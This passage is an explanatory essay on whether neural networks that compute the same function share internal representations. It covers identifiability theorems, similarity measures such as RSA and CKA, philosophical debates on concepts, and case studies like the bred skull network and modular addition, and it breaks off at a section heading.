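Tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. Each hidden unit has an incoming weight b, a constant c that shifts the curve sideways, and an outgoing weight a. Swapping two units along with their weights doesn't change the function the network computes. Neither does reversing the signs of a unit's a, b and c, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). A network is minimal if no network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. Sussmann showed that two minimal networks that compute the same function can differ only by these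 changes. A minimal network with three hidden units therefore has exactly 3! × 2³ = 48 equivalent versions of that size.

This depends on the nonlinearity. The hidden units of a minimal network contribute curves with different positions or steepnesses, and no such curve is a weighted sum of finitely many others (plus a constant), so the function can be split into these curves in only one way. Stretching, which turned C into D, fails here because doubling the input to tanh doesn't double its output. Reordering units and flipping their signs changes no distance or cosine between hidden states, so all 48 versions have exactly the same representational geometry. For these networks, at least, computing the same function requires the same representation.

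A network fails the minimality condition if a hidden unit has an incoming or outgoing weight of zero, or if two units have the same incoming weight and shift, or exactly opposite ones. A unit with no outgoing weight can hold any signal without changing the function, like the idle unit of fruit sorter B. Two units with the same incoming weight and shift can divide their outgoing weight between them in any proportion. Weights picked at random would have zero probability of such an exact redundancy. But training doesn't pick weights at random, and Farrugia-Roberts suspects that it may favour redundant networks, because they compute simpler functions than their size allows.

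He also gives a procedure that decides whether two networks of this kind, redundant or not, compute the same function. It removes or merges redundant units, flips signs until every remaining incoming weight is positive, and sorts the units. The two networks are equivalent if the results are identical. The 48 versions of a minimal network are isolated from one another, but the weights of a redundant network can be changed continuously into those of any equivalent network of the same size without changing the output. If at least half the units are superfluous, there is always such a path with at most seven straight segments.

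*Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output* extends the conclusion to networks with many tanh-like layers, provided that the weights avoid some special values (for example, certain ratios between them must not be fractions with small denominators). *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form* proves a similar theorem for networks whose units feed back into one another. In *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019) ask whether the function also determines the number of layers and units. Theorems also exist for networks that turn negative values into zero, but they can't rule out stretching of the internal representation, so they determine less about its geometry.

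### The last layer of a language model

Large language models don't have the simple design that these theorems require, but a different argument applies to their last hidden layer. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) covers any model that turns its last hidden layer into probabilities in the usual way. After reading a text x, the model has a list f(x) of M activations in that layer, and each token y (a word or piece of a word) has its own list g(y) of M weights. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products to get a score, or logit, written f(x)·g(y). The probability that y comes next is e raised to this score, divided by the total of the same quantity over all tokens.

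The total is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them, a and b:

log p(a|x) − log p(b|x) = f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)).

Suppose a second model, with activations f\*(x) and token weights g\*(y), gives exactly the same probabilities after every text. The left-hand side is then the same for both models, so

f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)) = f\*(x)·(g\*(a) − g\*(b)).

Choose M pairs of tokens. Put the M differences g(a) − g(b) side by side as the columns of a matrix L, and do the same for the second model to get L\*. The M equations become Lᵀf(x) = L\*ᵀf\*(x), where the raised T means that rows and columns have changed places. If L and L\* have inverses, then

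f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L\*ᵀ f\*(x) = A f\*(x).

The matrix A contains only token weights, so it is the same for every text. The last hidden layers of the two models therefore differ only by an invertible linear map.

The diversity condition requires L and L\* to have inverses. This means that the tokens' weights must differ from one another in all M directions, which takes at least M + 1 tokens. With two hidden units, two tokens would give only one difference, and any activation at right angles to it would not affect the probabilities. Language models have plenty of tokens. The smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and 768 activations in its last layer.

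The matrix A can be any invertible matrix, including the one that turned C into D, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that distances or cosines match between the two models. But the models must share the information that a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, can extract. If a weighted sum of f(x) tracks whether a text is in French, then some weighted sum of f\*(x) tracks it equally well. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) uses a similar theorem, which also allows for a constant shift, to argue for a particular choice of probes.

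The theorem is less surprising than it sounds, because the last hidden layer is a linear recoding of the model's own output. The equations above show that Lᵀf(x) is a list of differences between log probabilities, so anything a linear probe can find in that layer, it could also find in the log probabilities. It would be odd if models with the same outputs could differ much there. The two models can still compute this layer by different steps, and even have different numbers of layers, because the proof makes no assumption about how either computes f(x).

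No two independently trained models assign exactly the same probabilities, so Roeder and colleagues also checked whether the theorem approximately holds in practice. They ran four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences and measured how close the layers of each pair of models came to being linearly related. The last layers came closer than any of the three earlier layers tested. This is what we would expect from the theorem, although all four models belong to the same family.

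### Nearly equal outputs

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that a small difference in two models' probabilities does not guarantee a small difference in their last layers, if the difference in probabilities is measured by the standard Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each text, KL divergence averages the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each token, weighting each token by its probability in the first model. Tokens that are unlikely in the first model therefore count for very little.

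Suppose two classifiers see a photo of a lemon.

| Label | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Lime | 0.00019 | 0.00001 |
| Tomato | 0.00001 | 0.00019 |

The KL divergence for this photo is only about 0.0005, yet the first classifier assigns lime 19 times the probability of tomato, and the second does the reverse. In the derivation above, these ratios between label probabilities determine the hidden layer. If both classifiers became more confident about the lemon, so that the probabilities of lime and tomato each fell by a factor of a hundred, the KL divergence would fall by the same factor, but the classifiers would disagree just as much over which label comes second.

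Nielsen and colleagues prove this idea by constructing two models. In the first, each label has a direction in the last hidden layer, and the inputs with that label cluster around it. The second has the same directions but assigns them to different labels and moves the clusters accordingly, so labels that were neighbours in the first model may be far apart in the second. Increasing the label weights makes both models more certain of the same answers without changing any hidden activation. In their numerical example, the KL divergence between the models' outputs fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the weights grew sixfold. A score that would be 1 if the two hidden layers were linearly related stayed at about 0.001 throughout.

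They also report two training runs of the same image classifier. Both runs put trucks next to cars, but one put ships on the trucks' other side and the other put horses there. The runs had nearly the same error on new images. This is weaker evidence than the proof, because the KL divergence between the runs was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't close in the relevant sense. The researchers had also restricted the last layer to two dimensions, which leaves little room to place ten kinds of object consistently.

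Nielsen and colleagues get a guarantee by using a different measure of how far apart two models are, the log-likelihood variance distance. They first rescale the log probabilities of each label by how much they vary relative to a reference label. They then measure how much the gap between the two models varies across inputs and across labels, and take the worst case. A constant gap is harmless because it doesn't affect how inputs differ from each other. If the distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the last layers, on a scale where 0 is a match, is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of activations. With 768 activations, the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. Nielsen and colleagues' own image classifiers weren't close enough for it to apply.

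*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up by Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), uses a simpler measure called logit distance, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the models' logits after each model's logits are shifted to have a mean of zero. For the lemon photo, the distance is about 4.2, and it would stay the same however confident the classifiers became. A small logit distance guarantees that the last layers are close to linearly related. A small KL divergence guarantees this only if no label's probability falls below some minimum, and then only weakly. If the labels are 50,000 tokens, that minimum can't exceed 1/50,000, so the bound on the squared logit distance is at least 23 million times the KL divergence.

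This has consequences for distillation, in which one network, the student, is trained to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The usual method minimises the KL divergence between their output distributions. Nielsen and colleagues tried it with a teacher that had learnt to classify pictures of 33 kinds of bird and to represent an attribute such as the colour of the crest. The students classified the birds better than the teacher did, but a linear probe could recover the attribute from their last layer only slightly more often than chance, which was about 3%. Students trained to match the teacher's logits classified the birds somewhat worse than those trained in the usual way, but kept much more of the information about attributes. So a student can give nearly the same answers as its teacher without having the attribute available in the same form. The information might still be there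 when a linear probe fails, in a form that only a more complicated probe can read.

### The layers in between

The theorems differ in what they assume and in which layers they cover.

| Result | Kind of network | What it assumes | Hidden layers covered | What follows for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braun and colleagues | Linear, two layers of weights | Best possible fit to the training data | The only one | Geometry almost free, or unique up to rotation and reflection if the relevant norms are minimal |
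| Sussmann | One hidden tanh layer | Same output on all inputs, no redundant units | The only one | Same activations up to order and sign |
| Roeder and colleagues | Any network with the standard probability output | Same probabilities on all inputs, diversity, equally many activations in the last layer | The last | Same activations up to an invertible linear map |
| Nielsen and colleagues, variance distance | As for Roeder and colleagues | Small distance, a slightly stronger diversity condition | The last | Approximately linear relation |
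| Nielsen and colleagues, logit distance | As for Roeder and colleagues | Small distance, logits that vary in all M directions | The last | Approximately linear relation |

None of them covers the middle layers of a language model, where one would look for concepts used in many different predictions. These layers are difficult partly because language models contain small linear networks like C and D. Most language models are transformers, which use components called attention heads to decide how much one token should draw on another. A head computes a list of numbers called a query for one token and a list called a key for the other, multiplies the lists entry by entry, and uses only the sum of the products. Stretching the queries and shrinking the keys to match leaves that sum unchanged, as *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) explains. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation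 Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) studies a common variant in which several heads share their keys. It proves that, under certain conditions, invertible matrices of this sort account for every way to change the weights within each group of heads without changing the output.

That result concerns a single attention layer. According to *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026), it is an open problem whether the function of a deep stack of such layers determines its weights up to changes of this kind. Any positive answer would need to exclude redundant parts, because an unused unit in a middle layer can compute anything without changing the output. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) raises the further difficulty that some changes to the weights might affect the outputs too slightly to notice in practice. It is not known how common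 this is in trained networks, or which internal measurements or interventions would distinguish two networks with the same function.

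## How can the representations of two different networks be compared?

No theorem establishes how closely the middle layers of two trained networks must match, so researchers have to record the activations and compare them. Comparing them unit by unit doesn't work, because one network may have more hidden units than the other, and even if both have the same number, the fifth unit in one has no particular connection to the fifth unit in the other. One of the earliest solutions to this problem came out of a dispute between philosophers.

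### The dispute over shared spaces

If a layer has three units, each activation pattern is a point in a three-dimensional space with one axis per unit. In 1989, the philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that concepts are positions in such a space, and that concepts with similar meanings are close together. Lemon would be near lime and far from lorry. In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) say this view explains why people largely agree on which things are similar, recognise a word faster after a related one, and treat some members of a category as more typical than others.

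Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued against the proposal in 1992. They said that two concepts can occupy similar positions only if they are in the same space, and that two spaces are the same only if their axes stand for the same properties. But Churchland needs an account of sameness of meaning to say when two axes stand for the same property, and his theory was supposed to provide that account. Networks with different numbers of units don't even have the same number of axes. Fodor and Lepore also objected to holism, the view that the content of each thought depends on the content of all the thinker's other thoughts. They argued that communication becomes impossible if what I mean by "dog" depends on what I mean by "lightbulb".

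Laakso and Cottrell accept that a representation gets its meaning from its relations to others, but deny that the two networks' spaces need the same axes. Two maps of a country can differ in scale and orientation and still show the same towns as close together. A reader can check this by comparing the distances between towns on each map, without aligning the maps.

### Correlating distances

One way to compare two networks is to give both the same inputs, measure the distance between every pair of activations within each network, and correlate the two lists of distances. Shifting, rotating or reflecting all of a network's activations doesn't change the distances, and an overall difference in scale doesn't affect the correlation.

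Networks C and D from the last section both return their input, but D's hidden layer multiplies the first number by ten and shrinks the second.

| Pair of inputs | Distance in C | Distance in D |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1.41 | 10.0 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| (0, 1) and (1, 1) | 1.00 | 10.0 |

The average distance is 1.138 in C and 6.70 in D. The distances differ from these averages by 0.276, −0.138 and −0.138 in C, and by 3.30, −6.60 and 3.30 in D. Multiplying each difference in C by the matching difference in D and adding the products gives about 1.37. The squared differences add up to 0.114 in C and 65.3 in D, and the square root of the product of these totals is about 2.73. The correlation is 1.37 / 2.73 = 0.50. Two networks can therefore give the same output on every possible input and still score only 0.50. Fruit sorters A and B get a perfect 1 because their geometries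 differ only in scale.

Laakso and Cottrell tested their method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave different groups of networks different forms of input, which they compared to the sense organs of different species. One group received decimal readings of the light from each sample at twelve wavelengths. A second received the same readings as 96 binary digits, and a third received each reading as a bump of activity spread over five units. A fourth received only the digits of the sample's serial number, which carried some information about colour because the samples were numbered in order of colour.

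For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units. Networks with the same encoding had correlations above 0.87, so the random starting weights made little difference. Correlations between networks with different encodings of the light readings were above 0.8, but the inputs were already similar, which makes this result less impressive. Distances between the decimal inputs had a correlation of nearly 1 with distances between the bump inputs, and of about 0.6 with distances between the binary ones. The serial numbers were almost unrelated to the other encodings, and the networks that used them matched the others somewhat less well.

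In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but those with three to ten had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another if they shared an encoding. The correlation between networks that received light readings and networks that received serial numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell attributed to shorter training. Their results are good evidence that the number of units makes little difference, but much weaker evidence that creatures with very different senses would end up with the same geometry. Part of any correlation comes from the task, because networks that learn to put the same samples into the same five categories will tend to have small distances within a colour and large ones between colours.

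### Is similarity enough?

Churchland used these results to defend his theory. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that similarity of content couldn't replace identity of content, even if similarity could be measured. Things are always similar in some particular respect, and it can matter which one. Being in a coma on one's deathbed is similar to being dead, but a theory on which "dead" covers both would get the truth of many sentences wrong. A zircon looks much like a diamond, but someone who wants a diamond won't settle for a zircon.

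This is a good objection to treating a correlation of 0.93 as 93% of a shared concept. The correlation measures how well two sets of distances match, whereas whether two states both refer to lemons is a yes-or-no question. The measurement can still be useful to someone who wants to know about geometry.

Fodor and Lepore also objected that people with different histories know different things about the same object, which they called the collateral information problem. A pastry cook may associate lemons with butter and sugar, and a naval historian may associate them with scurvy, so the distances around "lemon" will differ between them even if both have the concept. Churchland needs a way to tell which distances determine the concept and which reflect only what a thinker happens to believe about the object, but a correlation treats all distances alike. Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist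 Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't help Churchland meet this challenge. Their networks aren't a hard test of the problem, because they all learnt from the same samples with the same labels and had little opportunity to acquire different background knowledge.

### Clusters as carriers of content

Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, puts less weight on exact distances. After training, the activations in a hidden layer often fall into clusters, which Shea proposes are the vehicles of content. On the stronger version of his proposal, a point's exact position within a cluster doesn't matter, just as a computer chip treats every voltage below a threshold as a 0. He chooses clusters because the next layer will treat nearby points similarly, whatever its weights.

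A cluster gets its content from the examples that land in it. It represents the presented item as having the property those examples share, provided the property distinguishes them from the examples in other clusters and is relevant to the task. For example, the hidden layer of NETtalk, a network that learnt to pronounce English text, separated vowels from consonants, although its task was to identify individual sounds. Shea thinks we need to attribute such contents to explain why networks often classify new examples correctly. A new example lands in an existing cluster because it has the relevant property. If it lands there without the property, the network has misrepresented it.

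This gives Fodor and Lepore the identity they asked for. Two networks with different weights and different numbers of units have clusters with the same content if the clusters track the same property, however far apart the clusters are. It is difficult, though, to find out which property a cluster tracks. Shea mentions an unpublished case of a network that was trained to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs and failed completely on a new batch. In the original batch, the photographs with tanks had all been taken in the morning and those without tanks in the afternoon, and the network was responding to the light. A network that really detected tanks could have had exactly the same clusters on that batch.

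Shea doesn't claim that clusters are concepts. A cluster's content is a whole claim, such as "this one is a vowel", rather than a part that the network can recombine with others to make new claims, so clusters don't meet the generality constraint. Still, a reusable representation needs something inside the system to carry its content, and clusters are a reasonable candidate.

### The methods in use today

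Laakso and Cottrell's procedure is one version of what neuroscientists call representational similarity analysis, or RSA. Researchers show the same stimuli to two systems, make a table for each system of the distances between its responses to different stimuli, and correlate the two tables (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022, *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*). They can choose among several measures of distance and of correlation. Because the method doesn't match units to units, it can compare a brain scan with recordings from single cells, or a monkey's brain with a computer program. A high correlation shows that the two systems group those particular stimuli in similar ways.

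Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2019, compares tables of similarities instead of distances. In its simplest (linear) form, one first subtracts each unit's average over all the inputs. The similarity Kᵢⱼ between inputs i and j in one network is then what one gets by multiplying their two lists of activations entry by entry and adding up the products. Lᵢⱼ is the same quantity in the other network. The score is

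CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²),

where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs, including each input paired with itself. This is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, so it is 1 if one table is a multiple of the other. For C and D, with the three inputs above, it is 0.79. The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics* calls CKA the de facto standard in machine learning and notes that it is formally equivalent to RSA once RSA includes a similar centring step. It establishes much the same thing, then, in spite of the separate name.

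Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Researchers take the early layers of one network and the late layers of another, join them with a small extra layer, and train only that layer. If the hybrid does the task as well as the second network, the first network's activations contain what the second network's late layers need, in a form that the extra layer can convert. For example, C's first layer can be stitched to D's second layer with an extra layer that multiplies the first number by ten and divides the second number by ten. The hybrid works perfectly, although the distance correlation was only 0.50.

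Almudévar and Ortega (2026) point out in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that one successful stitch doesn't show that two representations are equivalent. An early layer of a network always stitches into a later layer of the same network, since the layers in between already do the conversion. Stitching the later layer into the earlier one often fails because the layers in between have discarded information, so a fair test needs a stitch in each direction.

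### High scores from a single pixel

Similarity scores can be high even when two networks respond to different things. Suppose Network E has one hidden unit that copies the yellowness of a fruit, and the network's output is twice that number. Network F does the same with the fruit's length.

| Fruits (yellowness, length) | Distances in E | Distances in F | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.2), (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.9) | 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7, 0.4 | 1 |
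| (0.1, 0.5), (0.5, 0.1), (0.9, 0.5) | 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4, 0, 0.4 | −1 |

On the first three fruits, E and F have the same outputs and the same geometry, although one ignores length and the other ignores colour. On the next three, the correlation is the lowest possible. Dujmović and colleagues call a misleading match like the first a "mimic effect". They call it a "modulation effect" when the score depends on which inputs are chosen.

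Dujmović and colleagues produced both effects in realistic networks. They trained one image classifier on ordinary photographs of ten kinds of object, and others on the same photographs with one altered pixel whose location indicated the category. The classifiers trained on altered photographs were perfect on those photographs but near chance on ordinary ones, so they relied entirely on the pixel. For one group, the researchers chose the pixel locations so that categories close together in the ordinary classifier's representations also had pixels close together. On altered photographs, the RSA score between this group and the ordinary classifier was about as high as the score between two ordinary classifiers. When the locations didn't follow the ordinary classifier's geometry, the scores were much lower. All the scores were low on photographs without the pixel.

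Next they used recordings from a region of macaques' brains that helps to recognise objects. Networks that relied on a small patch in the image matched the monkeys' geometry as well as networks trained on natural images did, if the patches were in suitable places. Natural confounds might not be arranged so conveniently, so in a further study, which used human brain responses, they placed the pixels according to the category tree instead of the brain data. Pixels for living things were near one another, for example, and so were pixels for faces. The networks that used these pixels again matched the brain as well as ordinary ones did. This is the most worrying result, because many properties follow the same tree. Dogs, for instance, resemble cats more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture.

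Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are likely, not just possible. That goes slightly beyond their evidence because, as they admit, their experiments can't show whether such a confound explains any published result. They still recommend using RSA to test specific hypotheses, for instance by working out what the table of distances would look like if a system responded only to brightness and then checking whether the real table fits.

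Someone who agrees with Churchland could reply that the geometry is the representation, so the pixel networks do represent the altered photographs as the monkey does. But the match disappears when the pixel is removed, so on this view, whether two systems represent the world in the same way would depend on which pictures the experimenter picked.

### Why one measure's "same" is another's "different"

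Every measure of similarity ignores some differences between representations, and researchers disagree about which ones to ignore. Nearly all measures ignore the order of the units. Klabunde and colleagues report an argument by Raghu and others that a measure should also ignore any invertible linear change, because the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such changes can affect training. A measure that ignores them also can't distinguish most networks when there are more units than inputs. With 1,000 units and 500 inputs, a linear map can turn almost any set of activations into almost any other. Ignoring rotations can also be a mistake, for example if someone has designed a representation so that one axis represents brightness. Whichever differences a measure ignores, scores for large models need correcting for the models' size.

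Almudévar and Ortega propose to make this choice explicit. They build on the idea of usable information, which depends on who is trying to use it. Let V be the set of predictors available to some observer, such as all linear ones. The usable information that a representation Z provides about Y is

I(Z → Y) = H(Y | nothing) − H(Y | Z),

where H is the lowest average error that any predictor in V can achieve, first without Z and then with it. A powerful observer may find information in Z that a limited one can't extract. Two representations are the same for an observer and a task if neither provides any usable information about the answer that the other lacks. In stitching, the observer consists of the second network's late layers plus whatever the extra layer can do.

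Almudévar and Ortega compare representations without reference to a task. They measure how much of the variation in each layer the observer can reconstruct from the other, and take the lower of the two results as the score. A more powerful observer can raise the score but never lower it. C and D show this effect, again with the same three inputs.

| Measure | Score for C and D |
|---|---|
| Distance correlation | 0.50 |
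| Reconstruction using only shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling | 0.63 |
| CKA | 0.79 |
| Reconstruction using any linear map and shift | 1.00 |

The distance correlation, CKA and the stricter reconstruction score are all unaffected by shifts, rotations, reflections and uniform scaling, but they give different scores. An intermediate score therefore means little unless the measure is named. The measures do tend to rise and fall together. Almudévar and Ortega compared thousands of pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers, but didn't test language models. Among the simplest designs, the stricter reconstruction score accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% of the variation in RSA.

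The proposal also shows how two representations can count as the same for a task even when one holds less information. Suppose a third fruit sorter has a single hidden unit that holds yellowness plus length. It stitches perfectly to A in both directions, since the output needs only the sum. But nobody can reconstruct A's hidden layer from it, because a fruit that scores 0.9 for yellowness and 0.7 for length has the same sum as one that scores 0.7 and 0.9. Almudévar and Ortega prove that two representations that can be converted into each other without loss are equivalent for every task that depends only on the input, but that two that are equivalent for one task may differ for others. In their experiments, pairs of layers matched better when the task was to sort images into 20 broad groups than into the 100 classes within those groups.

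They see it as an advantage that their account lets researchers choose the observer. But the choice shouldn't be arbitrary when the question is about concepts. The information that matters then is what the network itself can use, so the most relevant observer is the rest of the network, and a linear map is at best a rough stand-in for it.

### Mechanism and reference

A high score is evidence of a shared mechanism only to the extent that other explanations are unlikely. The evidence is stronger if the inputs separate properties that usually go together. Even a perfect score on all possible inputs wouldn't prove that the mechanism is shared. A and B score 1 on every measure in the table above, but changing their activations would show that their mechanisms differ. The Transmitter compares similarity scores to a correlation biologists found in the 1960s between the thickness of part of a mammal's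 kidney and how concentrated its urine can be. The correlation mattered because it helped reveal how kidneys work.

Scores are even weaker evidence about reference. All these methods compare activations with other activations, so the outside world affects the scores only through the choice of inputs. Two identical fruit sorters, one trained on lemons and the other on citrons, would score 1 on every measure. On Shea's theory, their clusters could still have different contents, because the examples that produced them had different properties.

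## What is found inside small networks that behave identically?

Mechanisms are easiest to compare in small networks, because researchers can check a network's behaviour on every relevant input and then examine and alter every unit.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position (how far across, how far up, and how far from the centre) and returns the pixel's colour. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels shows the network's output for all 65,536 positions.

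One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor picked favourites from 15 pictures, and the program made new ones by altering and combining the networks that produced the favourites. The site set no target, but at some point a skull appeared. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as a series of ordinary layers without changing what it calculates. They then trained a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to reproduce the colour of every pixel. The training used gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and it produced a skull that looks identical to the original.

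Each hidden unit also has an activation for every pixel, so Kumar and colleagues could draw each unit's activations as a picture. In the bred network, these pictures become symmetrical in the early layers and stay that way. Different units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are an irregular patchwork, and the left and right halves don't match until the output layer.

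Kumar and colleagues also varied single weights and redrew the skull each time. In the bred network, many weights had an effect that a person could name, such as opening the mouth or closing one eye, and the result still looked like a skull. In the trained network, the changes distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. The published figures show selected weights, but the full set is available online. The networks for a butterfly and an apple from the same website differed in a similar way, and one weight in the bred apple network only swings the stem.

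The trained network's apparent disorder probably isn't due to the choice of axes. A hidden layer can look disordered just because its axes are rotated, but when Kumar and colleagues redrew the trained network's activations along the directions in which they varied most, the activations looked only slightly tidier. They also changed groups of weights in random directions, which doesn't favour any set of axes. The bred network's skull still changed in meaningful ways, while the trained network's skull still lost its structure. They couldn't try every set of axes, so a tidy one could still exist.

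### What "fractured" and "entangled" mean

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one regularity in several disconnected places, and entangled if things that should vary separately affect one another. In an entangled network that draws portraits, for example, changing the hair colour might also change the trees in the background.

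Two tiny networks illustrate fracture. Network G has one hidden unit that computes |x|, the distance of a point x from the midline, and its output copies that unit. Network H has one unit that responds only on the right, max(0, x), and another that responds only on the left, max(0, −x), and its output adds them. Both networks output |x| for every input. Now suppose we raise one outgoing weight in each network from 1 to 1.1, and in H we change the right-hand unit's weight.

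| x | Output of both before | G after | H after |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

G remains symmetrical and H doesn't, because H has a separate route for each side.

The bred network uses the same state for both sides of the skull, but it has no state that stands for symmetry itself, so Kumar and colleagues go too far when they say it "knows" that the skull is symmetrical. Still, a concept has to be reusable, and the bred network reuses its states in a way that the trained one doesn't. This difference is therefore relevant to concepts, even though neither network meets the full standard for having one.

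Kumar and colleagues also mean the skull as an analogy for language models. Each pixel corresponds to a prompt, and the whole picture to everything the model would say, so a model could answer every question well and still be fractured inside. They offer some evidence that real models are fractured. GPT-3, an old language model, correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but got the total wrong every time for chickens, ducks and geese. An image generator from 2025 could draw an extra thumb on a man's hand but not on an ape's. GPT-4 solved both counting problems, but it might have used a single method of adding or just several good ones.

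These examples show inconsistent behaviour, which could have other causes, such as a shortage of pictures of apes' hands. The analogy is also weak because the trained network learnt from one picture, while a language model encounters addition in many settings. Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to unify the two sides, but they leave that experiment to others. It is also unclear why the bred network was so orderly, though the cause might have been the visitors' taste for symmetry, the way the program started with small networks and grew them, or the sequence in which features appeared. The experiment shows that the same behaviour can come from an orderly or a disorderly mechanism, but not how often language models resemble the network trained on the skull.

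### Same actions, different saliency

A network can also control an agent, such as a taxi that has to pick up a passenger before it runs out of fuel. The network's policy is the rule that selects an action in each state. If the environment is partly random, watching two policies for a while won't show whether they are the same, because one may have been luckier.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) tests whether networks behave identically using model checking, a method for proving facts about a system by exploring its possible states. Gross, Betten and Spieker trained several networks on the same examples of expert choices, with different random starting weights. For each network, a program worked out which states its policy could reach and how likely each move between them was. Policies with identical results behave identically in that environment,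 as far as the task is concerned.

Gross and colleagues then ranked the input features by saliency, which measures how much a small change in each feature would change the network's output. They found policies that behaved identically but had different rankings. For example, fuel might rank first in one policy and location in another.

They describe this as a difference in internal structure, but saliency depends only on the function a network computes. Fruit sorters A and B have different hidden layers, yet their saliencies are the same because adding 0.1 to either input adds 0.1 to the output of both. Different rankings therefore mean that the policies' outputs differ somewhere, perhaps in the scores each policy uses to pick the best action or in states the agent never reaches.

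Networks E and F from the last section show how this can happen, since one uses only yellowness and the other only length. Saliency reveals the difference, but so would testing both networks on a long green fruit, which they would classify differently. Gross and colleagues also found that combining several of their policies could work better than using one when the environment changed, which makes sense if the policies would act differently in unfamiliar states.

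A difference in saliency also does not show a difference in concepts. A cautious driver and a reckless one can share the concept of fuel even if the gauge influences the cautious one much more. And fuel can have high saliency in a policy that has no reusable representation of it.

### The clock and the pizza

Modular addition is addition that starts again from zero at a fixed number, like the hours on a clock. Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Researchers have studied this task closely because small transformers learn it perfectly and use methods that people can work out.

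In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that one such network places the numbers around circles and adds them by adding angles. On a clock face, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their sum is 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°, the position of 2. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues called this procedure the clock and found that other networks use a different one, which they called the pizza.

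The pizza procedure takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 9 and 5, the midpoint lies in the direction of 7, and doubling 7 gives 14, which is 2 on a clock face. For 11 and 3, it lies in the direction of 1, and doubling 1 also gives 2. Since 1 and 7 are opposite each other, both midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and these lines cut the disc into slices.

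| Sum | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9 + 5 | 7 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 | cannot tell |

The procedure fails for 10 + 4 because those numbers are opposite on the circle, so their midpoint is the centre. Networks avoid this by using an odd number of positions and several circles. With 53 numbers, two numbers 26 apart are almost opposite on the ordinary circle, so their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. On a second circle that places successive numbers two steps apart, the same two numbers are neighbours, so their midpoint is 0.998 from the centre.

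If θ is the angle between successive numbers, the scores that one circle gives to a possible answer c are

clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c)).

The extra factor in the pizza is the distance of the midpoint from the centre. It doesn't depend on c, so unless it is zero, it doesn't change which answer scores highest on that circle, but it does change the margin by which it does so. Only the pizza's scores depend on how far apart a and b are, which gave Zhong and colleagues one way to tell the procedures apart. Networks with ordinary attention tended to use the clock, networks that had to give both numbers equal attention tended to use the pizza, and some networks used both.

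*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken et al., 2025) argues that these two mechanisms are versions of one. In the paper's account, all these networks get approximate information about the answer from several circles and combine it, much as one can recover a number from its remainders after division by several others. The formulas for the two mechanisms partly support this, because both contain the term that picks out a + b. But the mechanisms produce that term through different steps, and predicting which sums a damaged network would get wrong requires knowing which steps it used.

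### A small core in common

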